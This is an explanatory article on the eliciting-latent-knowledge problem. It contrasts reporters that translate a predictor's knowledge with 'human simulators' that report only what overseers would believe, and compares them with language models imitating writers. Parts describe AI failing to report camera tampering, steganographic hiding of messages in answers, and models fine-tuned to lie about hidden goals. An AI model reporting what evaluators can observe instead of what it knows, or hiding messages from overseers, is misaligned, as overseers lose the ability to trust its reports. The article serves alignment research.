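# The human simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge and the evidence that language models imitate writers

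## Predictors, reporters and the writers behind the text

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of training an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, even where the people asking cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu introduced the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), while working at the Alignment Research Center. They were particularly worried that a system might learn to answer every question the way a human would, human errors included, while its own computation contained better information. They called such a system a human simulator.

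Language models, the programs behind chatbots, seem to do something similar. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and when many people believe a false answer to a question, the models have often repeated it. How relevant this is to the human simulator depends on how each kind of system learns, so this section defines the terms first.

### How a language model learns to answer

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units ("neurons") joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes over a very large number of examples, and the weights come to encode whatever patterns reduce those mistakes.

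In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue. The model receives the opening of a book, a news article or a forum thread and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes the model as a conditional distribution, p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}), which gives the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. A model with only this training is called a base model.

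Predicting text well takes considerable ability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it well, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. But a base model is scored on the probability it gives to the words that actually follow, not on whether they are true, so if the writer made a mistake, the model scores well by giving that mistake high probability.

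Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, which is called fine-tuning or post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model inputs paired with the outputs they want, called labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own outputs, and developers reward the ones people prefer and penalize the others. The person or model that supplies the labels or ratings is the judge. The judge can be less capable than the model being trained, and training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one is called weak-to-strong training.

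A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with every input. Researchers look in the activations for what a model has inferred, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them.

Andreas gives a clean example. He imagined an encyclopedia by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. He generated 10,000 short documents, each by a single author and with no mark of who that author was, and trained a small network to predict the text. He then took the network's internal state at the fifth token of each document and fitted a simple linear classifier to it. On new documents the classifier named the author's type correctly 98% of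 the time, where blind guessing would manage about a third. The network had picked up a fact about authors that no document contained, because the fact helped it guess the next proposition. (A probe's success shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, one has to change the activations and see whether the output changes too.)

A probe is trained to answer a single question. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) wanted open-ended answers, so they fine-tuned a language model on another model's activations, paired with questions and answers about them. The resulting decoder answers in ordinary sentences, and its uses include recovering hidden instructions given to the other model. Models of this kind can be called activation readers.

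Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim of eliciting it as finding patterns in the activations that point to the truth even when the model's overt output is false. The gap between knowledge and output can matter in ordinary uses, such as telling AI-written text from human text. *Represented but misread* (2026) links language models' poor performance at this task to a wider worry about honesty, which is that training may leave a model's answers inconsistent with the information it holds internally.

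### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explained the problem through a story that they call a simplified caricature. A diamond sits on a pedestal in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and anti-theft machinery. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it.

The core of that system is a predictor, which takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches many action sequences for one whose footage would rate well. Footage of a diamond on its pedestal rates well, but a convincing fake or a camera that someone has tampered with produces the same footage. A wide enough search might find a plan of that kind, and an owner watching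 the screen would approve it. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat those too.

They hoped to use what the predictor already knows. If it correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, its calculations almost certainly account for the tampering. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the theft (the quotation marks are theirs), and the remaining task is to put that knowledge into words.

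This can matter even when the predictor and the owner receive the same data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a drone that streams its camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. To the operator, the laser readings are a meaningless cloud of points, but the drone's software can infer an object's size and distance from them.

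To extract the predictor's knowledge, the developers add a reporter, which is a trained part or a second model that takes the predictor's internal computation and answers questions about it. They train it on the question of whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, using easy cases in which a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and human judges can label the right answer with confidence. Then they ask the same question in a hard case, where no judge could tell.

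Two very different reporters could come out of this training. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. From the net, one can compute how probable each value of a variable is given the evidence. They admit that no real network is this tidy, but they want a method that would work at least in tidy cases. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack." The predictor's net might have no such variable, only one for every point in space that records what is there.

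The direct translator converts one net into the other. It searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, checks which of the human's categories the diamond's location falls under, and answers accordingly. The human simulator uses only what a person could have seen, namely the video and the list of actions, and works out what that person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator as giving what the human *should* believe and the human simulator as giving what the human *would* believe.

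Let z be everything the predictor has inferred, v the footage and actions that a human can inspect, and q the question. The direct translator computes T(z, q), where T is a translation into human terms. The human simulator computes H(v, q), where H is the human's way of reasoning from evidence. Anything in z that leaves no trace in v, or only a trace that humans cannot read, has no effect on the human simulator's answer.

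In its *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center compared the two reporters in worlds where the camera shows a diamond. With an open theft for contrast, the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" are these:

| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
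| A thief takes it and fools the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the case where the camera is fooled. A judge who can label only cases like the other two will therefore give both reporters full marks. This is the basis of the argument that training on human labels may produce the human simulator.

The direct translator can still be wrong. If a thief's trick fools the predictor too, the translator will report that the diamond is on the pedestal. Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which give the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. A direct translator is honest, and its answers are truthful where the predictor's model is accurate. A human simulator may be truthful on almost every question people think to ask, but it is honest only when its answer happens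 to match the one the predictor's model makes most probable.

Friedl and colleagues also prefer the term "evaluation simulator," because the scores could come from a weaker model or some other mechanism instead of a human. The older pair of names is still in use, and recent work applies it to language models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses it for a model whose internal features track the truth while its outputs fit whatever the evaluator can currently observe. It presents this only as a hypothesis about how models work.

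Christiano and colleagues count a failure only when the question is a plain one about the world, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. This definition matters for interpreting experiments because it excludes borderline cases and deep conceptual puzzles. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center identified the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

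### A question about knuckles

Language models offer a more everyday example of a machine that repeats what people say. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It replied that you may develop arthritis.

The evidence is against the common belief that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. *Knuckle Cracking and Hand Osteoarthritis* (deWeber, Olszewski and Ortolano, 2011) surveyed 215 people aged 50 to 89 who had all had an X-ray of the right hand. Of those with osteoarthritis in the hand, 18.0% cracked their knuckles, compared with 23.2% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of years people had cracked their knuckles made no difference either. The sample was small and came from people who had some reason to get an X-ray, and deWeber conceded to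 Popular Science, in *Will cracking my knuckles give me arthritis?*, that only a controlled experiment could settle the matter completely. Still, the claim has no good support, and Lin and colleagues marked it false.

TruthfulQA calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if a model gives it because people often write it. GPT-3 also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is off by a factor of about ten, but that isn't an answer people commonly write. The model had not learned multiplication well enough, and a better predictor of text would make fewer such errors. It would have no such reason to stop saying that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, since many people who write about knuckle cracking make that claim.

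The wider tendency is writer imitation, in which a language model answers as the probable writer of the text would. Andreas shows why predicting text leads to this. Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but someone who begins a document with "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" apparently does, so a model trained only to predict the next words has to estimate what else such a person would claim. Wording, style and source all give hints about the writer. The implied author is the writer these hints suggest, including that writer's level of expertise. The same model would probably answer the knuckle question differently in a chatty advice column than in a rheumatology textbook.

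A model can also learn personas, which are clusters of writers with shared traits. It can infer a persona from a text and then continue the text in that persona. Marks and colleagues use the word for any character a model has learned to simulate, including fictional ones. They argue that post-training mostly refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant, and that chatbot users are in effect talking to this character. They are unsure how complete this account is.

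We can't tell from GPT-3's answer alone whether it in any sense knew better about knuckles. Lin and colleagues said in 2021 that, with the methods of the time, they saw no systematic way to establish whether a model really "knows" an answer it fails to give.

A human simulator and GPT-3 both output what a person would say. The simulator reports that the diamond is safe because someone watching the screen would think so, and GPT-3 warned that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis because people who write about knuckles say so. But evidence that language models imitate writers does not necessarily show that a reporter trained on a judge's labels would simulate the judge. The judge watching the screen supplied the labels for the reporter's training, whereas the people who wrote about knuckles were only the source of the text.

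The theoretical case for the human simulator comes first, followed by a closer comparison of the two mechanisms, because without that comparison it is hard to tell what any experiment is evidence of. The experiments begin with benchmarks, which record only models' answers, and then prompts that change the implied author. Training experiments come next, some in which the researchers know who wrote the training text and some in which a weaker judge provides the labels, as would happen for a reporter. Probing experiments then look inside models that give false answers. Activation readers follow, since they resemble the SmartVault's reporter more closely than any chatbot does, and deployed assistants that adjust their answers to the listener come last.

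## The theoretical argument that human labels can train a human simulator

The person who labels the reporter's training data watches the footage, works out what happened in the vault and writes down an answer. A reporter that copies this reasoning will match the labels perfectly. Christiano and colleagues claimed that no method they could think of rules out such a reporter, not that training would certainly produce one. They tested each method by playing a kind of game against it.

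### A game between a builder and a breaker

One player, the builder, proposes a way to train the reporter. The other, the breaker, describes a situation in which that training might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people arrive at their labels. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder can respond by pressing for details until the scenario contradicts itself, or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter. If neither works, the builder has to propose a new method.

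In this worst-case analysis, a method has to work no matter what internal machinery training gives the predictor, so one plausible counterexample rules it out, however rarely it would come up. The breaker's counterexamples must be plausible, so Christiano and colleagues ignore a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". It would fit all the earlier labels, but they expect ordinary training techniques to eliminate anything so arbitrary.

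They set the bar this high because they feared a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, since researchers can try many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. But when the breaker wins, we learn only that the method isn't guaranteed to work, and it might still work on every system anyone builds.

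### Two Bayes nets and one set of labels

In the breaker's opening scenario, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. Every variable in a Bayes net has a table of probabilities that depends only on the variables whose arrows point to it. Running the net forwards is easy, because one can draw a value for each variable in turn, working from the top down. Inference, which means working backwards from an observation to its causes, can be very hard because it requires weighing every possible explanation of the observation.

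Two nets can give different probabilities of theft for the same footage. Suppose the owner believes that thieves take the diamond on 1 night in 100 and that 1 in 1,000 of those thieves fools the camera. Before watching the footage, the owner gives "stolen, with the camera fooled" a probability of 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 and "safe" a probability of 0.99. The footage shows a diamond, so the owner now puts the chance of a theft at about 1 in 100,000. The predictor's net might also include the voltage on a wire, and tonight's actions might drive that voltage to a level that corrupts the camera's memory. The predictor could then be nearly certain of a theft. The owner's arithmetic is correct, but the owner's net has no variable for the voltage.

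*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* defines an idealized human's answer to a question q as Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)). Here s is a possible history of the world as the human understands it, O(s) is what the human would observe if s had happened, and ω is what the human did observe. The human keeps only the histories that fit the observations, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and answers q using the resulting distribution. A human simulator does this calculation on the predicted footage, while a direct translator converts the predictor's own conclusions into an answer.

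Because the two reporters agree on every training case, they have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The standard training algorithm, gradient descent, changes the weights only to lower the loss, so the labels don't favor either reporter. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the AI will decide for inscrutable reasons of its own or just flip a coin. Researchers call the inscrutable reasons inductive bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions more easily than others that fit the data equally well. With perfect labels, which reporter training produces depends on this bias.

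### What a few wrong labels do

Labels are rarely perfect. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 of them wrong, always for the same sort of reason, such as a trick of the light that they misread every time. The human simulator makes the same 20 mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator gives the true answer every time and matches 980. Training now favors the simulator. Suppose both reporters then face 100 cases of tampering that the predictor has picked up but no person could detect:

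| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched, if all 1,000 are right | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labels matched, if 20 of the 1,000 are wrong | 1,000 | 980 |
| True answers in 100 cases of undetectable tampering | 0 | 100 |

These numbers are only an illustration, but they follow a rule from the appendix on data errors in Christiano and colleagues' report. A human simulator can copy any systematic error and so reach a lower loss. It gains nothing from random errors, such as tired labelers sometimes hitting the wrong key, because no reporter can predict which labels will be wrong.

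Correct labels can favor the simulator too. As the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* notes, an answer can be worded correctly in many ways, so a reporter rewarded for matching the words a person would choose needs a fairly good model of how that person thinks. The discussion proposes penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, and Christiano and colleagues adopt the same remedy. They would also train an AI critic to point out how a label could be wrong, so that people label only the cases they are sure about, and they would recheck or discard the few labels with an outsized influence on the reporter.

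Suppose developers add a penalty P that they hope will be larger for human simulators. Training then minimizes the share of labels the reporter fails to match, plus λP, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. In the example, the human simulator's total is 0 + λP_S and the direct translator's is 0.02 + λP_T. Training favors the translator only if λ(P_S − P_T) is greater than 0.02, the label error rate. If the labels had no errors, any advantage in the penalty would be enough.

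This is why Christiano and colleagues treat labeling errors as the lesser problem. A method that favored the translator when the labels were perfect would automatically tolerate a few mistakes. If the reporter needed only 10,000 labels, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be enough. If it needed a billion labels with no errors at all, the rate would have to be around 1 in a billion, which they thought might be achievable with enough care and paranoia. They acknowledge that others, including the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have put more weight on data quality.

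### Why better labels do not settle it

One remedy for labelers' ignorance is to use labelers who know more. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues who are watching the footage, and then label the cases. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, but the direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the trick.

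But a more diligent human simulator can check for all hundred flaws, as a person with enough patience would, and match the operator's labels as often as the translator does. It fails only when the vault's AI exploits something no person knows about, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. No operator could have planned an attack like that, so the training data contains no such case with a reliable label.

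Perhaps AI assistants could teach people about the transistors. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to help people judge matters beyond their own ability, such as debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods work and that the assistants are honest, but object to the cost of training. Gradient descent keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not anybody can understand it, while an assistant has to turn its knowledge into something a person can follow. They suggest that a system that can explain why each protein folds as it does could be far more expensive to train than a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

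"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, out of concern that developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it. If that limit is reached before people understand everything the predictor has learned, training can produce a reporter that simulates people who are as well informed as the limit allowed.

Imitative generalization is a speculative way around this. It searches over possible changes to the human's own net and keeps the one that lets people predict the footage best, instead of explaining the predictor's discoveries to them one by one. Ideally, the improved net would add something about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the net that predicts best has no such variables, and someone using it could label what the footage shows but not the events behind it. Christiano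 and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code for the simulation we live in. We might recognize ourselves in it after a few years of study, but we would still need a way to tell whether we had matched the code to the right things, which is the original problem.

### Penalties meant to favor translation

The two reporters can match the same labels, so the builder next looks at how a reporter arrives at its answers. The builder could then penalize features that only a human simulator should have.

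Penalizing complexity is a natural way to favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but it may fail if the predictor represents the world in very fine detail. The human simulator needs a model of everything that goes into human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's variables and the human's. The length of that dictionary depends on the predictor. If the question is how many people are in a room, the entry for "person" might be short for a predictor that represents solid objects. It is longer for one that represents molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for physical fields. The model of human reasoning stays the same size, so eventually it may be simpler than the dictionary.

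Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. Their predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and have learned to recognize objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally, from how these totals change. To find an object, a translator has to store its exact pattern of cells, and the storage needed grows in proportion to the object's size. A human simulator stores only what people know about the object, such as its size and how it moves, and this grows more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator can be both simpler and faster than the translator.

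Penalizing computation time looks better than penalizing complexity because the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do the human's inference from scratch. If the training cases contained hard enough puzzles, the translator could have a lasting advantage. But the labels may never require the simulator to solve hard puzzles, and some puzzles, such as decrypting a message, could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, and they left open whether a clever dataset would make translation reliably faster.

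The developers also penalize reporters for relying on results that come late, or "downstream," in the predictor's computation. The predicted footage comes last. If a thief sets up a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen rips after he has gone, a translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that he takes the diamond, but a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show up on camera.

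In the counterexample, a more careful thief first rigs the camera to keep showing a diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can already infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, though it may not yet have computed whether he will steal it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine what people will believe now answers that the diamond is safe, and it finishes before a reporter that determines what actually happens to the diamond.

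Human simulators should also work with a wider range of predictors than translators do, because they need only the footage, whereas a translator's dictionary would produce gibberish with a different predictor. The developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator can avoid the penalty by spot-checking the predictor and answering nonsensically if it is unfamiliar. The check adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a simulation built from a few physical laws might be. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of work with Christiano on an earlier proposal of this type, identified numerous problems with that proposal and ways to patch some of them.

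Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many cases. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which it does 1% of the time. Another 1% of the time, the vault tampers with the camera so that everything looks fine. Among plans with a particular innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People can see the feature but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%.

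For plans with this feature, people expect the diamond to look safe about 2% of the time, but the predictor's correct estimate is about 50%. When the diamond does look safe, people consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely, and think either one alone would explain it. The human simulator therefore gives a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. If those were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time, but the simulator's estimate for both is below 1%. The direct translator gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, and treats the two as independent. Someone who looked at enough answers could spot the simulator by its odd correlation.

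But training against this check might just teach a reporter to pass it. The reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the odd correlations disappeared. Adjusting them in the right direction requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, but a model slightly better than the human's might be enough for that. Christiano and colleagues imagined a human's net of size N and a reporter that used a model of size 2N instead of a predictor of size 10¹² × N. They did not think this argument was at all conclusive and considered it quite possible that some consistency check would give translation a large advantage.

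### What the prize contest added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal only had to get past the counterexamples the Center had listed so far, and even the winners still had counterexamples. The Center had already considered most of the approaches and was surprised by how many entrants arrived at the same ideas.

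Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers can change even when the footage doesn't. But a human simulator can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the many worlds that fit the footage. Its answers then depend on the predictor's state without conveying anything the predictor has worked out.

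Others tried to detect the simulation. A reporter that contains a model of human reasoning should be easy to adapt to other tasks that involve predicting people, so the developers could penalize any reporter that adapts too easily. But a program can be scrambled so that its outputs stay the same while its parts become useless for anything else, and a simulator scrambled this way would pass the test. The Center argued that if simulation is much less demanding than translation, then even a scrambled simulator is less demanding than a translator.

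The largest group of prizewinning proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI. Victoria Krakovna, with Varma and Kumar, proposed a system in which one part works out what is going on and another produces the predicted video. The second part can get information only by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. Some training cases would take superhuman understanding to predict. A human simulator discards that understanding, which makes the predictions worse, so training should favor the translator.

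The weak point is steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A reporter could pass on extra information through its choice of words, for example by using different phrasings of "yes" to mean different things. Varma and Kumar's proposal penalizes long, unpredictable or unnatural answers, but its defenders concede that these penalties don't deal with steganography in general.

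In the Center's harder version, the reporter hides the message in the content of its answers. Footage leaves many facts open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and a reporter can encode information in its answers about them. Developers can avoid asking about the moon, but they have to ask whether someone has tampered with the camera, and where tampering is possible, the footage leaves that open too. A reporter might then also hide a message in its answer to the question people care about most. The Center called this a substantive additional pessimistic assumption, since encoding messages this way might take too much computation, and it gave prizes to proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

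Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal to penalize sudden changes in answers between similar situations. For example, a thief might put up a fake screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the tenth attempt fits between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, and a direct translator would say much the same about both, but a human simulator would abruptly switch from "stolen" to "safe." The penalty would help if similar situations always gave the predictor similar internal states, but they might not. A predictor that stores its information as sentences can reverse the meaning of one by adding "not," and then the direct translator's answers would change suddenly too.

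Another suggestion was to train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges and hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to simulate a judge who is more careful than any in the series but can still miss some kinds of tampering.

### Whether simulating a person is cheap

In most of its counterexamples, the Center supposes that the human simulator is, or could be, "much simpler and faster" than the direct translator. If the simulator were slower and more complex, the ordinary penalties on complexity and computation time would favor the translator, and scrambling the simulator or adding spot checks would only strengthen that preference.

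The Game of Life example shows that simulation can be easier than translation in principle. It might be easier still with real predictors, because a predictor that forecasts events involving people needs a good model of how people think, and a human simulator could reuse that model instead of building its own. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this argument, because they think the reporter might simulate people even without a model to reuse. They also say that translating the inner workings of existing neural networks may already be quite complex.

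On the other hand, the person to be simulated keeps getting harder to imitate. An ordinary labeler glancing at a screen might be easy to imitate, but once the operator's labels and the AI assistants are included, the simulator has to match the best conclusions that well-informed people could reach with a lot of help. The Center admits that this stronger simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to select, or might simply answer every question correctly. It wanted a new argument for why that would be so, and no contest entry had supplied one it found convincing.

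There may also be a limit to how hard translation can get. If the predictor has information about a theft, some part of its computation must already depend on whether the thief took the diamond. It would be strange if finding that part were vastly harder than building the whole predictor. Extra layers of physics make the dictionary longer, but Christiano and colleagues concede that the physical world has a limited number of layers. These points suggest that the breaker can't keep widening the gap between translation and simulation in every way, but they don't show that translation is easier.

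The premise is plausible for some predictors, which is enough for a worst-case argument. The game between builder and breaker cannot establish whether the premise holds for the systems people actually train, which is an empirical question.

### The odds, and the hope that honesty generalizes

Despite the failures they listed, Christiano and colleagues were hopeful. They first thought the hard part would be finding any penalty that favored the translator. By the end, several of their penalties seemed able to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%, though his coauthors had different views. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

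Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own calculations are, while a human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a story that people would find coherent. If researchers could trace the reason, they could favor the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the idea was vague and that they had no good definition of a "reason."

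Many researchers expect the problem to be much easier in practice. Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. The predictor already has a model of the situation, and putting that model into words may be the most natural way to answer. According to the Center, machine learning researchers often add that a system that starts out honest will probably stay honest, because switching to dishonesty would take a larger update than those needed to keep it honest.

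Several entrants turned this into a method that starts with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer, then improves the predictor in small steps and adjusts the reporter after each one. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that picks up a completely new way of representing the world, as if it had been following single cells in the Game of Life and began to follow whole moving objects as well. The reporter would suddenly need to learn a second translation. Simulating a human might be easier, and the result could be a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest.

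Experiments by Anthropic give the optimists some support. Its researchers fine-tuned models to lie, for instance about a hidden goal or a secret rule, and compared methods for making them honest. Training the models to be honest in general, on data unrelated to those tests, worked best, so honesty can evidently carry over from one kind of question to another. But the researchers had planted most of the lies themselves and could check the answers. The worst-case argument is about questions that nobody can check, which a human simulator may get wrong even after passing every test that people know how to set.

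## How imitating writers differs from simulating a judge

A human simulator predicts how one person, the judge who labeled its training data, would answer. A base model predicts the next words of a document that almost anyone could have written, so its answer to a question depends on who is probably answering. Their outputs can look identical, so writing down what each one computes helps to tell which of them an experiment has found.

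### A sum over possible authors

In Andreas's account of where text comes from, each document begins with an author who has certain beliefs and desires. The author forms an intention to communicate something and puts it into words, and the language model sees only the words. Let x be the text so far, a a possible answer, and i one of the authors who might have written x. The probability of the answer is then a sum over authors:

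P(a | x) = Σ_i P(i | x) × P(a | i, x)

The first factor is the probability that author i wrote the text. The second is the probability that this author would then answer a. A perfect text predictor would give every answer exactly this probability, and real models approximate it.

Suppose that only two kinds of people write about knuckles: experts, who answer correctly 95% of the time, and laymen, who do so 30% of the time. If the wording of a question suggests a 20% chance that an expert is answering, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 43%. If the wording suggests a 90% chance, the probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 88.5%. The model has the same information about knuckles in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from its estimate of who is answering.

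Two independent clues could be enough to cause such a change. If a Latin term and a mention of a clinical trial were each six times as common in experts' writing as in laymen's, together they would raise the chance that the writer is an expert from 20% to 90%. The output can change more abruptly than this probability does, because people often run a model so that it gives only its most probable answer. If all the false answers are the same, the true answer becomes the most probable once the chance of an expert passes about 31%, so a slight rewording near that point can switch the output between true and false.

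The model's own output also becomes part of the text it continues. Andreas points out that a language model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, and that each word it adds narrows the range of possible authors. If an answer happens to open like an advice column, the model will probably continue in that style.

His encyclopedia, with its A-, B- and O-type authors, illustrates this sum. The network had learned from equal numbers of each type. Of the documents it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. When Andreas replaced the network's starting state with the average of its states on A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type. So the network used the information about the author that the classifier had found. In a larger experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon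 reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the generated reviews were favorable.

No term in the sum stands for what the model itself believes. Andreas concludes that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. But predicting what experts write requires much of what they know, so the model may still contain the truth. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect, so it had both a layman's answer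 and the true one available in the same passage.

### Predicting a writer and predicting a judge

A reporter trained on labels differs from this in several ways:

| | Language model imitating writers | Reporter simulating a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whose answer it predicts | The probable writer of the text | The judge who labeled the training cases |
| What training rewards | Giving high probability to whatever the writer wrote | Matching the judge's labels |
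| Where a false answer comes from | A belief common among such writers | Evidence the judge cannot see or cannot read |
| Whether some human writer knows the truth | Usually | Possibly nobody does |
| Whether a changed prompt can bring the truth out | Often, by implying a better-informed writer | Not if better-informed people would be fooled too |
| What it computes the answer from | The text so far | Another model's activations, though it uses only what they encode of the footage and actions |

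In the notation above, the human simulator is a sum with one term, P(a | judge, v, q), because the judge is the only author. The answer a depends on the question q and on the footage and actions v. The idealized human in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* averages over possible histories of the world rather than possible authors. If several people supply the labels, the sum again runs over people, and a reporter might learn to guess which of them labeled a given case, but that wouldn't help it report tampering that none of them could detect.

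In pre-training, a model's loss on each answer is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what the writer wrote. If 20% of the writers are experts, 43% of the written answers about knuckles are true. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 43% has an average loss of about 0.68 (using natural logarithms), while a model that always gives it 95% has an average loss of about 1.73. Pre-training therefore strongly penalizes answering this question truthfully in every context. Training a reporter on correct labels does not penalize truthful answers, because the direct translator matches the labels as well as the human simulator does.

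The errors also have different origins. Someone who believes that knuckle cracking causes arthritis could correct the mistake by looking up the X-ray study. The SmartVault's owner has no such source to check, and even security experts watching the same screen would believe that the diamond is safe.

This limits what a prompt can do. Prompts that describe a truthful author do make language models answer more truthfully, as Andreas notes, but they help little when every author in the sum is nearly always wrong. Suppose that after near-perfect tampering an expert would say "stolen" 1% of the time and a layman 0.1%. Raising the chance that the author is an expert from 20% to 90%, which was enough to bring the knuckle answer to 88.5%, would then raise the chance of a true answer only from 0.28% to 0.91%.

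Some cases fall in between. A thief might confess years later, and the police report would then contain facts that nobody watching the screen could have known. A model trained on many such reports could learn to imitate writers who learned the facts later. But if nobody ever discovers the tampering, there is no such writer to imitate.

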